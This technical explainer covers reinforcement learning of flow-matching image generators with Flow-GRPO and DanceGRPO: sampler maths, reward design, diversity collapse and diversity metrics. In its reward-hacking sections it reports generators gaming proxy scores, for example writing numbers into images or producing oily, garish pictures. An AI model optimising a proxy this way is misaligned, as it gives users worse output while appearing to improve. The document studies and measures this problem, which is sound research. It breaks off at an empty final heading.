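# Diversity and reward hacking in group-relative policy optimization of flow-matching image generators

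## How does a flow-matching image generator learn from rewards?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Developers first pretrain it on a large collection of captioned images, so that it produces similar pictures. They can then add reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes images, an automatic scorer rates them, and training shifts the generator toward images like those that scored well.

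In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for learning from rewards, to generators based on flow matching, the design behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. But this kind of training can also spoil images in ways the score doesn't measure, or make every image for a prompt look the same.

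### From noise to image

Most current flow-matching generators use rectified flow, which Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) introduced in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Training takes a real image x_0 and a sample of Gaussian noise x_1 of the same size, and blends them according to a time t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 0 the blend is the finished image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. (The 2022 paper numbers time the other way round.) As t grows, x_t moves along a straight line with constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and outputs an estimate of that velocity, v_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training minimizes the squared error, averaged over random images, noise samples and times:

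L(θ) = E ‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The lines joining many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same blended point, so the point alone doesn't determine which pair produced it. The output that minimizes squared error is therefore the average velocity of all the lines through that point. These averages make up the ideal velocity field. Following this field from noise transforms the noise distribution exactly into the image distribution, even though individual paths bend away from the original straight lines.

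To generate a picture, the sampler draws x_1 at random and solves the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dx_t/dt = v_θ(x_t, t) from t = 1 down to t = 0. In practice it takes short steps, each from time t to a slightly smaller time s:

x_s = x_t + (s − t)·v_θ(x_t, t)

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 such steps by default. A single step would usually produce a blur, because pure noise contains no information about any particular image, and the average velocity there points toward the average of all images that fit the prompt. As a picture emerges, fewer images remain compatible with it, so the direction becomes more specific. Only the starting noise is random, so the same prompt and the same seed (the number that fixes that noise) give the same image every time.

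Most generators also use classifier-free guidance. At each step, one network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. Ho and Salimans (2022) showed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that this improves the quality of individual images but reduces their variety, so a generator's images may already be less diverse before reinforcement learning begins.

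### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Calculating the probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation, because noise could have turned into that image by a vast number of routes. This makes it impractical to use the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which would treat the whole image as one decision and raise the probability of images that score well. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way around this problem for diffusion models, which are older relatives of flow-matching models. The standard samplers for diffusion models add a little random noise at each step.

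Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) treats every denoising step as a separate decision. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the scorer rates the finished image.

This helps because a single step has a simple probability. The next image comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ_θ depends on the network and whose spread σ the sampler fixes in advance. With c for the prompt, the log-probability of a step that landed on x_s is

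log p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) = −‖x_s − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

One evaluation of the network gives μ_θ, so the calculation is exact and takes little compute. Training stores each full sampling run, called a rollout, and adjusts the weights to make the steps of high-scoring rollouts more probable. Every step in a rollout gets credit for the same final score, whether it determined the composition or refined a shadow.

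Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v1.4 on rewards such as file size and a predicted aesthetic rating. On both, DDPO did better than retraining the generator on its own images with more weight on the higher-scoring ones.

### Comparing images within a group

A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so training needs a baseline. Earlier methods often trained a second network, a value model, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, dropped the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training, and used the average score of several answers to the same question instead. This is GRPO. Applied to images, it has the generator produce a group of G images for one prompt, and gives each image an advantage:

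A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of image i. Flow-GRPO uses groups of 24 images. DDPO had already applied a similar idea to image generation, normalizing rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt.

Suppose a group of four images earns rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, and the standard deviation is √((0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04)/4), or about 0.141.

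| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.41 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +1.41 |

(Software that divides by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.163 and advantages of ±1.22.) Training makes the steps behind the best image more probable and those behind the worst less probable, while the two middle images contribute nothing. Advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group, so adding 0.3 to every reward changes no advantage, and four equal rewards give no signal. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the differences.

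The update itself works step by step. For each stored step, training computes the importance ratio

ρ = p_θ(x_s | x_t, c) / p_old(x_s | x_t, c)

where p_old belongs to the model that produced the rollout. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change. Training then maximizes the following quantity, averaged over all steps and images:

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2, the quantity for the best image in the example grows with ρ until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so the step stops influencing the weights. For the worst image, the influence stops once ρ falls below 0.8. If a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the gradient so that training can correct it. The ratio is clipped because the rollouts came from the old model and become less reliable as the new model moves away from it.

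The original form of GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, which is a weight β times a measure of how far the current model has moved from a reference model. The reference model is usually the generator before reinforcement learning.

### What the scorers measure

Rewards based on object checks, such as GenEval's, use an object detector. For counting prompts, Flow-GRPO sets r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, where N_ref is the number of objects requested and N_gen is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. For prompts that specify colors or positions, the image gets part of the reward for the correct count and the rest for the correct color or position.

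A text-legibility reward uses optical character recognition (OCR) software to read the writing in a picture. The prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, and the reward is r = max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0). N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text, and N_ref is now the number of characters requested. A sign that reads "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" needs one edit in six characters and scores 0.83.

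Rules like these cannot judge whether people like an image. Learned preference scores such as PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are meant to estimate this. Their developers fine-tuned CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, on people's preferences among generated images. The output is a single number that mixes visual appeal with fit to the prompt. Training data for such scorers has grown. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on about 5 million human votes.

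All of these rewards are proxies for what users want, and some are poor ones. A counting reward gives full marks to a five-legged giraffe as long as the detector recognizes it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A reward based on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

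### Reward hacking and diversity collapse

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while image quality, prompt fidelity or diversity gets worse. Black and colleagues saw this when they trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with a vision-language model as part of the scorer. The generator began to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

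Other cases are subtler. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS alone, its HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372 while its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. They also report that models trained only on HPS tend to produce unnatural, "oily" images. Adding a CLIP score as a second reward raised GenEval to 0.687, but HPS rose only to 0.343. Ban and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev. They optimized it against PickScore and, separately, against their own scorer, and in both cases the reward kept climbing while actual quality leveled off and then declined. They used a different training algorithm from GRPO, so at least part of the problem probably lies in the rewards.

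Diversity collapse means that images generated for the same prompt from different seeds become nearly alike. Liu and colleagues saw it when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, even though their measures of image quality did not fall. They count it as reward hacking, and it fits the definition above whenever the reward has also risen. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) instead defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be of lower quality or to contain undesirable patterns, so a set of attractive near-duplicates might not count.

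Reward hacking and loss of diversity can each occur without the other. For example, training a generator on a preference score could raise its reward and lower image quality without reducing variety. Given the prompt "a harbor at dawn", different seeds would still produce different boats, buildings and viewpoints, but every picture would have garish colors and melted rigging.

Suppose the prompt is "a beach" and a scorer rates noon and sunset beaches equally on average, with some random error. A few lucky scores make sunsets more common, and later errors happen to favor sunsets too. Once the groups contain no noon beaches, comparing images within a group can't bring them back. The same process can narrow the sunsets down to one composition. The generator has lost variety, but this is not reward hacking, because the average reward has not changed and each picture is as good as before.

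### Why a deterministic sampler does not fit

The GRPO update depends on the importance ratio, and an ODE sampler gives no usable ratio. From a given x_t, the sampler moves to one definite point instead of drawing from a Gaussian, so σ is zero and the log-probability formula divides by zero. After even a tiny change in the weights, the new model's step generally lands somewhere else, so the stored step has zero probability under the new model.

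One can still compute a probability density for an ODE's outputs, but this requires tracking the divergence of the velocity field, the rate at which neighboring paths spread apart. Liu and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the work on online reinforcement learning for flow models as finding tractable updates despite this difficulty.

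The other obstacle is exploration. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trying variations and favoring the better ones, but with an ODE sampler the only source of variation is the starting noise. Training therefore can't compare different choices at a middle step from the same start. DanceGRPO gives every image in a group the same starting noise, so an ODE sampler would produce G identical images with equal rewards, leaving nothing to learn from. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO therefore both replace the ODE during training with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at each step.

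## How do Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add randomness to the sampler?

Flow-GRPO (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and DanceGRPO (Xue and colleagues) make the ODE sampler random by adding Gaussian noise at every step and changing the rest of the step to remove roughly as much additional noise. Without that change, the added noise would ruin the images. The network is trained on inputs with a certain amount of noise at each time t, and any extra would build up from step to step and still be visible at the end. Both methods use the same equation, but with different amounts of noise.

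### Keeping the distribution the same

Running the ODE sampler many times for one prompt, each time from different starting noise, gives a range of noisy images at each time t. Their probability density, p_t(x), is the marginal distribution at time t. The random sampler should have the same marginal at every t, including t = 0, where the images are finished. A given starting noise will no longer lead to the same image, but the overall distribution of images should not change.

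Both methods use the random sampler only for training and the ODE sampler for testing. If the two samplers produced different distributions, training could improve images that users never see.

Under the ODE, the velocity field v carries probability from place to place without creating or destroying any. Sampling runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so it is convenient to write down how the density changes as t falls:

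−∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(v p_t)

Here ∇· is the divergence, which measures net flow out of a point. Now let every short step of length h also add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t√h, and let b be the velocity that the new sampler follows. Its density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which has an extra term for spreading:

−∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(b p_t) + ½σ_t² ∇²p_t

The same kind of term describes heat diffusing through metal. Noise flattens the peaks of the density and fills in its valleys.

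For equal marginals, the right-hand sides of the two equations must match. Because ∇p_t equals p_t ∇log p_t, the spreading term is the same as ½σ_t² ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), and the two sides match if

b = v − ½σ_t² ∇log p_t

The gradient ∇log p_t, known as the score, points toward more probable noisy images. The sampler moves backward in time, so it travels along −b, and the correction pushes it in the direction of the score. That push toward likely images exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. (Liu and colleagues take a slightly longer route. They first find an SDE that runs from image to noise, then apply a standard formula for reversing it.)

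### Getting the score from the velocity

The network outputs a velocity, not a score, but for rectified flow one gives the other. Take a fixed image x_0. Its blend with noise, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, is Gaussian with mean (1 − t)x_0 and standard deviation t, so the score of that Gaussian is

−(x_t − (1 − t)x_0)/t² = −x_1/t

Many pairs of image x_0 and noise x_1 could have produced the same x_t. Averaging over these pairs gives the score of the whole distribution, −x̂_1/t, where x̂_1 is their average noise. Each pair has velocity x_1 − x_0 and satisfies x_t + (1 − t)(x_1 − x_0) = x_1. The ideal velocity v is the average of the pairs' velocities, so averaging this equation over the pairs gives x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t)v.

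Putting this into the formula for b gives the SDE that both methods use:

dx_t = [v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)] dt + σ_t dw

The last term is the fresh noise, where w is Brownian motion. Computing the correction requires no second network and no extra evaluation of the original one.

### One step and its probability

A computer has to take steps of finite length. For a step from t to s, with Δ = t − s, both methods use the Euler–Maruyama rule, which calculates the drift once at the start of the step and holds it fixed:

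μ_θ = x_t − Δ·[v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)v_θ)]

x_s = μ_θ + σ_t√Δ·ξ

where ξ is a new sample of standard Gaussian noise. The next state now comes from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t²Δ, so DDPO's formula for the log-probability of a step applies, and the importance ratio can be calculated.

The code makes one change to this by averaging the log-probability over all D numbers that make up the noisy image instead of summing it, as the copy of Flow-GRPO's sampler in *UniRL-Zero* (2025) shows. Averaging replaces the true ratio with its D-th root, and because D is in the tens of thousands, the result stays very close to 1. This helps explain why DanceGRPO clips at a range of only 0.0001, and why *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001.

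The KL penalty also becomes easy to calculate. The current model and the reference model take Gaussian steps with the same spread, so the divergence between them depends only on the distance between their means:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²Δ)

Both means start from the same x_t, so this simplifies to the squared difference between the two velocity predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends on t, Δ and the noise schedule.

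### When the two samplers match

According to *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the marginals are equal for any amount of noise, provided the scores are exact and time is continuous. In practice this means an accurate velocity field and small steps.

The correction is computed from the velocity field, so the velocity field has to be accurate. The ODE sampler uses any error in the network's velocity unchanged, while the SDE sampler multiplies it by 1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t). Classifier-free guidance causes a mismatch even with a perfect network, because the exaggerated velocity is no longer the average that the derivation relies on. Reinforcement learning may cause another mismatch, because it changes the network to raise rewards and nothing in the GRPO objective keeps the output equal to the average velocity for the images the model now produces. The ODE and SDE samplers could therefore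 match at the start of training and gradually diverge.

Small steps matter because the Euler–Maruyama rule ignores the fact that fresh noise changes the velocity and the score during the step. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, made the resulting error visible by rewriting the step in terms of the finished image that the network implicitly predicts, x̂_0 = x_t − t·v_θ, and the predicted noise x̂_1:

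x_s = (1 − s)·x̂_0 + (s − Δσ_t²/2t)·x̂_1 + σ_t√Δ·ξ

The ODE step is (1 − s)·x̂_0 + s·x̂_1. The SDE step keeps the image term, (1 − s)·x̂_0, and replaces some of the predicted noise, x̂_1, with fresh noise, but it adds slightly more noise than it removes.

Take Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = 0.7 and ten equal steps. A step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4 should end with noise of standard deviation 0.4. It keeps 0.351 of predicted noise and adds 0.221 of fresh noise, and since independent noises combine as the root of the sum of squares, the total is 0.415. With forty steps, the step from 0.5 to 0.475 ends at 0.4758, which is almost right. The last of the ten steps, from 0.1 to 0, should leave no noise at all but leaves about 0.08. (Real schedules space the steps unevenly, so the actual figures differ.)

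According to Wu and colleagues' formula, the excess variance in one step grows with the square of the step's length. Taking four times as many steps therefore cuts the excess per step to a sixteenth and the total to roughly a quarter. This agrees with the general result in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) that the Euler–Maruyama rule's error in the final distribution shrinks in proportion to the step length. Zou and colleagues show that the excess appears even with a perfect model and a dataset of a single image, so a better network would not help.

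At least two fixes have been proposed. Wang and Yu's sampler, CPS, removes exactly enough predicted noise to bring the total to s. Zou and colleagues argue that CPS's results vary too little while several different images are still possible, because it builds the next state around the network's average guess at the finished image. Their sampler, PRECISE, holds that guess fixed during a step, instead of the velocity and the score, and solves the rest of the SDE exactly. It matched the best scores of earlier samplers on the optimized rewards in 13.1% to 53.2% less training time.

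### The two methods side by side

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO appeared within days of each other and made different choices on almost everything except the SDE.

| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Main image generators | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion v1.4, FLUX.1-dev, HunyuanVideo-T2I |
| Rewards for images | GenEval rules, text legibility, PickScore | HPS-v2.1, CLIP score |
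| Noise schedule σ_t | a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7 | constant, 0.3 |
| KL penalty | used | omitted by default |
| Starting noise | separate for each image | shared by all images for a prompt |
| Images per prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Denoising steps in training | 10 | 25 for FLUX and HunyuanVideo, 50 for Stable Diffusion |
| Hardware | 24 A800 GPUs | 32 H800 GPUs for flow-based image generators, 8 for Stable Diffusion |

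DanceGRPO also trains video generators, using up to 64 GPUs and rewards for motion and visual quality. In each iteration, it samples 12 images for each of 32 prompts, or 384 in all, and updates the weights four times. It trains on a random 60% of the denoising steps to save computation. Flow-GRPO saves memory by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, while the original network stays fixed.

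Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they saw little difference without it, and they shared the starting noise because separate noise led to reward hacking and instability in their video runs. They also recommend turning off classifier-free guidance while sampling from FLUX and HunyuanVideo, because guidance made training less stable. Stable Diffusion v1.4 needs guidance to produce reasonable images, so for that model they trained the predictions with and without the prompt together, which took about twice the memory.

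The noise schedules differ more than is apparent from their formulas. The table below gives σ_t at three times and the size of the correction relative to ordinary denoising, σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t). Zou and colleagues use this ratio to measure how much extra denoising the sampler requires from the network.

| Time t | σ_t, Flow-GRPO | σ_t, DanceGRPO | Extra denoising, Flow-GRPO | Extra denoising, DanceGRPO |
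|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mostly noise) | 2.10 | 0.30 | 24.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 (nearly finished) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 24.5% | 40.5% |

Flow-GRPO adds a lot of noise in the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise, and less later. This schedule keeps the ratio constant at a²/2. DanceGRPO adds noise at a constant rate, so its ratio is small at the start and large near the end. Wang and Yu accordingly find that the noise error is worst near the end (t = 0) for DanceGRPO and near the start (t = 1) for Flow-GRPO.

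Flow-GRPO's schedule divides by zero at t = 1, so its code uses 1 − s in place of 1 − t for the first step. Wu and colleagues calculate that this step then adds noise of standard deviation a, regardless of the step's length. The training library verl-omni offers both samplers, and its documentation, *DanceGRPO Trainer*, warns that Flow-GRPO's may be unstable near pure noise.

### Training on rough images

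Generating images takes much of the time in online reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues therefore used 10 denoising steps during training and kept the usual 40 for testing, a strategy they call denoising reduction. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Using 5 steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

A model can learn from ten-step SDE samples even though they look noticeably worse than finished images. One reason is that GRPO only compares images within a group, so a loss of quality that lowers every reward by the same amount has no effect. Another is that the rewards depend largely on features that remain visible in rough samples; for example, a detector can usually distinguish three giraffes from four in a grainy picture.

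The model's training also has to carry over to the finer schedule. The same network supplies the velocity at every t, and the 40-step sampler passes through the same range of noise levels as the 10-step one. A change that makes the network place a fourth giraffe at high noise should therefore help with both samplers.

This argument fails when rough sampling changes the ranking, for example if grain lowers a delicate watercolor's score more than a bold poster's. Preference scores seem more susceptible to this than object counts. Wang and Yu trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with only six sampling steps and tested it with 28. Flow-GRPO's sampler reached 23.90, while their less noisy sampler, CPS, reached 24.25. On GenEval, where training used ten steps and a KL penalty, both samplers ended at 0.97, though CPS reached that score sooner.

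Wang and Yu also changed the log-probability formula, so the runs differ in more than image noise. But when they made the same change to Flow-GRPO, it learned faster at first and finished at about the same level as before. The cleaner samples are therefore the more likely explanation for the higher PickScore, although the gap is small compared with the gain from training, which started from a PickScore of 22.06.

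### What the first experiments achieved

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, mostly by improving skills the original model was weak in. The score for placing objects in the requested positions rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and the score for counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95. The original model could already draw a single requested object almost every time. In a separate task, the accuracy of text in images rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

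These scores measure what training rewarded, so by themselves they show only that optimization worked. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the skills extended beyond the training prompts. When they trained on 60 classes of object and tested on 20 others, the overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on prompts for two to four objects, accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts for five or six, and from 0.02 to 0.12 on prompts for twelve. The model had evidently learned something about counting beyond the numbers it practiced, but it still failed more than half the time on five or six objects. A detector scored these tests too, so they cannot rule out images that score well but look wrong to people.

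The GenEval gain seems solid. Wang and Yu reran Flow-GRPO from its published code and got 0.95 without a KL penalty and 0.97 with one.

DanceGRPO's results cover more generators. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, Xue and colleagues raised the HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. On HunyuanVideo-T2I, the single-image version of a video generator, the score rose from about 0.23 to 0.33. Training always diverged when they used DDPO's objective with the rectified-flow SDE, so the SDE alone does not seem to be enough for stable learning. In a comparison that included FLUX on 240 prompts, human artists consistently preferred the trained models' outputs. This is better evidence of real improvement than the HPS score, but comparing images prompt by prompt would not show whether images from different seeds had begun to look alike.

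Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", meaning that rewards rose without an appreciable loss of image quality or diversity. The claim needs testing on other rewards and in longer runs. It also depends on the KL penalty, since their PickScore training lost diversity without it.

Other early evidence is less reassuring. Xue and colleagues show FLUX's images of a boy cycling on a country road before and after training, and note that different seeds tend to give similar images afterward. Wang and Yu acknowledge that the images they optimized for preference scores often contain too much detail, which they consider a form of reward hacking.

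## How are diversity and reward hacking measured?

Liu, Liu and colleagues based their report of very little reward hacking on scores that rate one image at a time. Flow-GRPO's main table gives quality and preference scores on DrawBench, a set of general prompts, but no diversity score. The evidence that images grew alike without a KL penalty consists of sample pictures. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the lack of a diversity measurement. They and others have since measured diversity, but the results depend a good deal on how they compute it.

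### Distance between seeds

The most direct measure takes several images of one prompt, made from different seeds, and averages how far apart they are. Comparing pixels would be of little use, since moving a dog slightly to the left changes most of them. A pretrained network therefore first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. For N images with embeddings e_1, …, e_N, the score is

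diversity = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ‖e_i − e_j‖²

averaged over prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, which presents a training method called DRIFT, use 40 prompts and 40 seeds, or 780 pairs of images per prompt. They calculate the score once with CLIP and once with DreamSim, which combines three networks and adds training on human judgments of visual similarity.

A very low score is good evidence of diversity collapse, but a high score is harder to interpret because a broken image also lies far from the others. Liu, Li and colleagues include DreamSim distance in DRIFT's reward but cap that bonus because noisy or low-quality outputs can inflate it. They also report three other measures, since a distance used as a reward is no longer an independent test. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise use DreamSim both to reward unusual images and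 to measure the result.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. For embeddings of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), so the choice of formula can double a score. DreamSim also has several versions, and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses one built on a single network. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the DRIFT paper reports a DreamSim diversity of 0.376 and the DiverseGRPO paper reports 0.128. The prompts and training also differ, so we can't tell from these scores which model had collapsed further.

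### The Vendi score

An average distance doesn't show how the images are grouped. The Vendi score estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. Let K be a table of similarities, in which K_ij is 1 if images i and j are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divide K by the number of images, n, and find the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

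The negated sum is the entropy of the eigenvalues, and zero eigenvalues add nothing to it. The score ranges from 1 to n (*Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, 2026).

If four images are identical, every entry of K is 1, and K/4 has one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0. The entropy is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. If all four are entirely distinct, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so K/4 has four eigenvalues of 1/4. The entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. If the images form two distinct pairs of duplicates, K has two blocks of ones, each of which gives K/4 an eigenvalue of 1/2. The entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.

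| Four images | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| All different, each pair with similarity 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 | 1.33 |
| All entirely distinct | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 2 |

Only the Vendi score distinguishes the two middle rows, which have the same mean distance. One set contains two pictures that each appear twice, and the other contains four different pictures that somewhat resemble each other.

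Because the maximum is n, Vendi scores are comparable only between sets of equal size. The score also depends on whether the set includes images from different prompts. Liu, Li and colleagues report a score of about 79 for the untrained Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 40 images per prompt. One prompt's images cannot score above 40, so the reported score apparently covers images from different prompts. If so, it partly reflects the variety of the prompts. A model that repeated a single picture for each of the 40 prompts could still score close to 40.

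Which differences affect the score depends on the network used to compute K. *Diversify Diffusion* uses SSCD, whose features barely change with lighting and color, so giving every picture the same golden glow might lower a generator's score only slightly. According to *GeoDiv* (2026), the Vendi score correlates moderately with variety in the pictures' main subjects but only weakly with variety in their backgrounds.

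### Comparison with a reference set

Other measures estimate how much of the original model's range remains. To compute recall, Liu, Li and colleagues embed images from the trained model and from the base model (the generator before reinforcement learning). They draw a sphere around each trained-model image, out to its tenth-nearest neighbor in the same set. Recall is the share of base-model images that fall inside at least one sphere. If the base model drew beaches at noon and at sunset and the trained model draws only sunsets, the noon beaches should fall outside the spheres, lowering recall.

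Recall also drops when a generator's images differ from the reference set but are no less varied. CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding, increases the diversity of Stable Diffusion v1.5's images on both DreamSim and Vendi. Its recall is only 0.66, compared with 1 for the base model, which is its own reference. Low recall therefore suggests collapse only if a measure that doesn't use a reference set also shows a loss of diversity.

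The same ambiguity affects Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of embeddings. A new style shared by all images can raise FID as much as a loss of variety can. Liu, Huang and colleagues also count SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, as a diversity metric. They use it to compare the trained model's images with the base model's, so it is a poor measure of how much the trained model's images differ from one another.

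They also report a score called BeyondFID, citing a 2025 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues. It is probably that paper's Image Retrieval Score, which Chen and colleagues describe in detail. This score matches each generated image to the most similar picture in a large reference collection, then counts how many different reference pictures were matched. If 100 generated images match 95 different pictures, the generator probably covers a large part of the collection. If they match only 10, more samples would probably keep returning the same few. A maximum-likelihood estimate converts the count into the fraction of the collection that unlimited sampling would reach. The score measures coverage but not quality, because even a poor image has a nearest neighbor.

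### DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure what they call preference mode collapse, in which training on a preference score drives a generator toward one favored look. The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. Its prompts specify the variation to produce, for example "in the style of Rococo", whereas most measures of diversity use vague prompts and record what varies in the images.

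| Kind of variety | What the prompts specify | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and facial features | Average similarity between face embeddings (lower is better) |
| Style | One of 27 art styles | Image Retrieval Score on a collection of paintings, relative to that of real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one kind | One minus the average overlap of object positions, for images of the same prompt |
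| Tone | Saturation, contrast or brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of these three properties |

The benchmark is good at detecting a generator that makes every image glossy and bright regardless of the prompt. But for identity, style and tone, it mostly tests whether different prompts produce different images. A model that follows every style word could therefore do well on these dimensions even if it draws the same Rococo fire hydrant from every seed.

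Two of the formulas can also count mistakes as diversity. The tone score measures only spread, so a model that made the "dimly lit" pictures bright and the bright ones dim would score as well as one that got them right. The layout score divides the overlap between two images by the larger of their object counts. If the prompt asks for three boats and the model draws two in one image and five in the next, the overlap cannot exceed 2/5, and the miscount looks like variety. DivGenBench results should therefore be reported with a prompt-fidelity score.

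### Do people agree with the metrics?

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of diversity metrics against human judgment in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. They collected 24,591 human annotations, mostly comparisons between two sets of eight images from different generators. Excluding ties, the Vendi score matched people's choice of the more diverse set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% in the quarter of comparisons where people saw the largest differences.

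The score did best when one set contained near-duplicates, which is fairly encouraging for research on diversity collapse. The result is much weaker support for using the score to claim that one training method preserves slightly more variety than another. Albuquerque and colleagues did not compare generators before and after reinforcement learning, so agreement could be higher or lower for that comparison.

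Human annotators also judged diversity more accurately when told which attribute to compare. In a pilot with known answers, annotators asked only which set was more diverse were right 30% of the time for sets of four and 27% for sets of eight, no better than chance. When the question named an attribute, such as the color of the apples, accuracy rose to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight. Asking annotators to count the variants first raised accuracy on sets of eight to 77.9%.

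*CLPIPS* (2026) cites a finding that existing similarity metrics agree only moderately with human rankings when people try to recreate an image by prompting. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected one million human judgments of how similar images are in particular aspects. Even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with these judgments, so the paper introduces TPIPS, a trained metric that takes the aspect as a text prompt and considerably reduces the disagreement. *T-DIG* (2026) computes a Vendi score from TPIPS, so it can measure variety in a single aspect, such as lighting or pose. For a generator trained on a preference score, separate diversity scores for faces, poses, backgrounds and lighting would be more informative than one overall distance.

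### Checking for reward hacking

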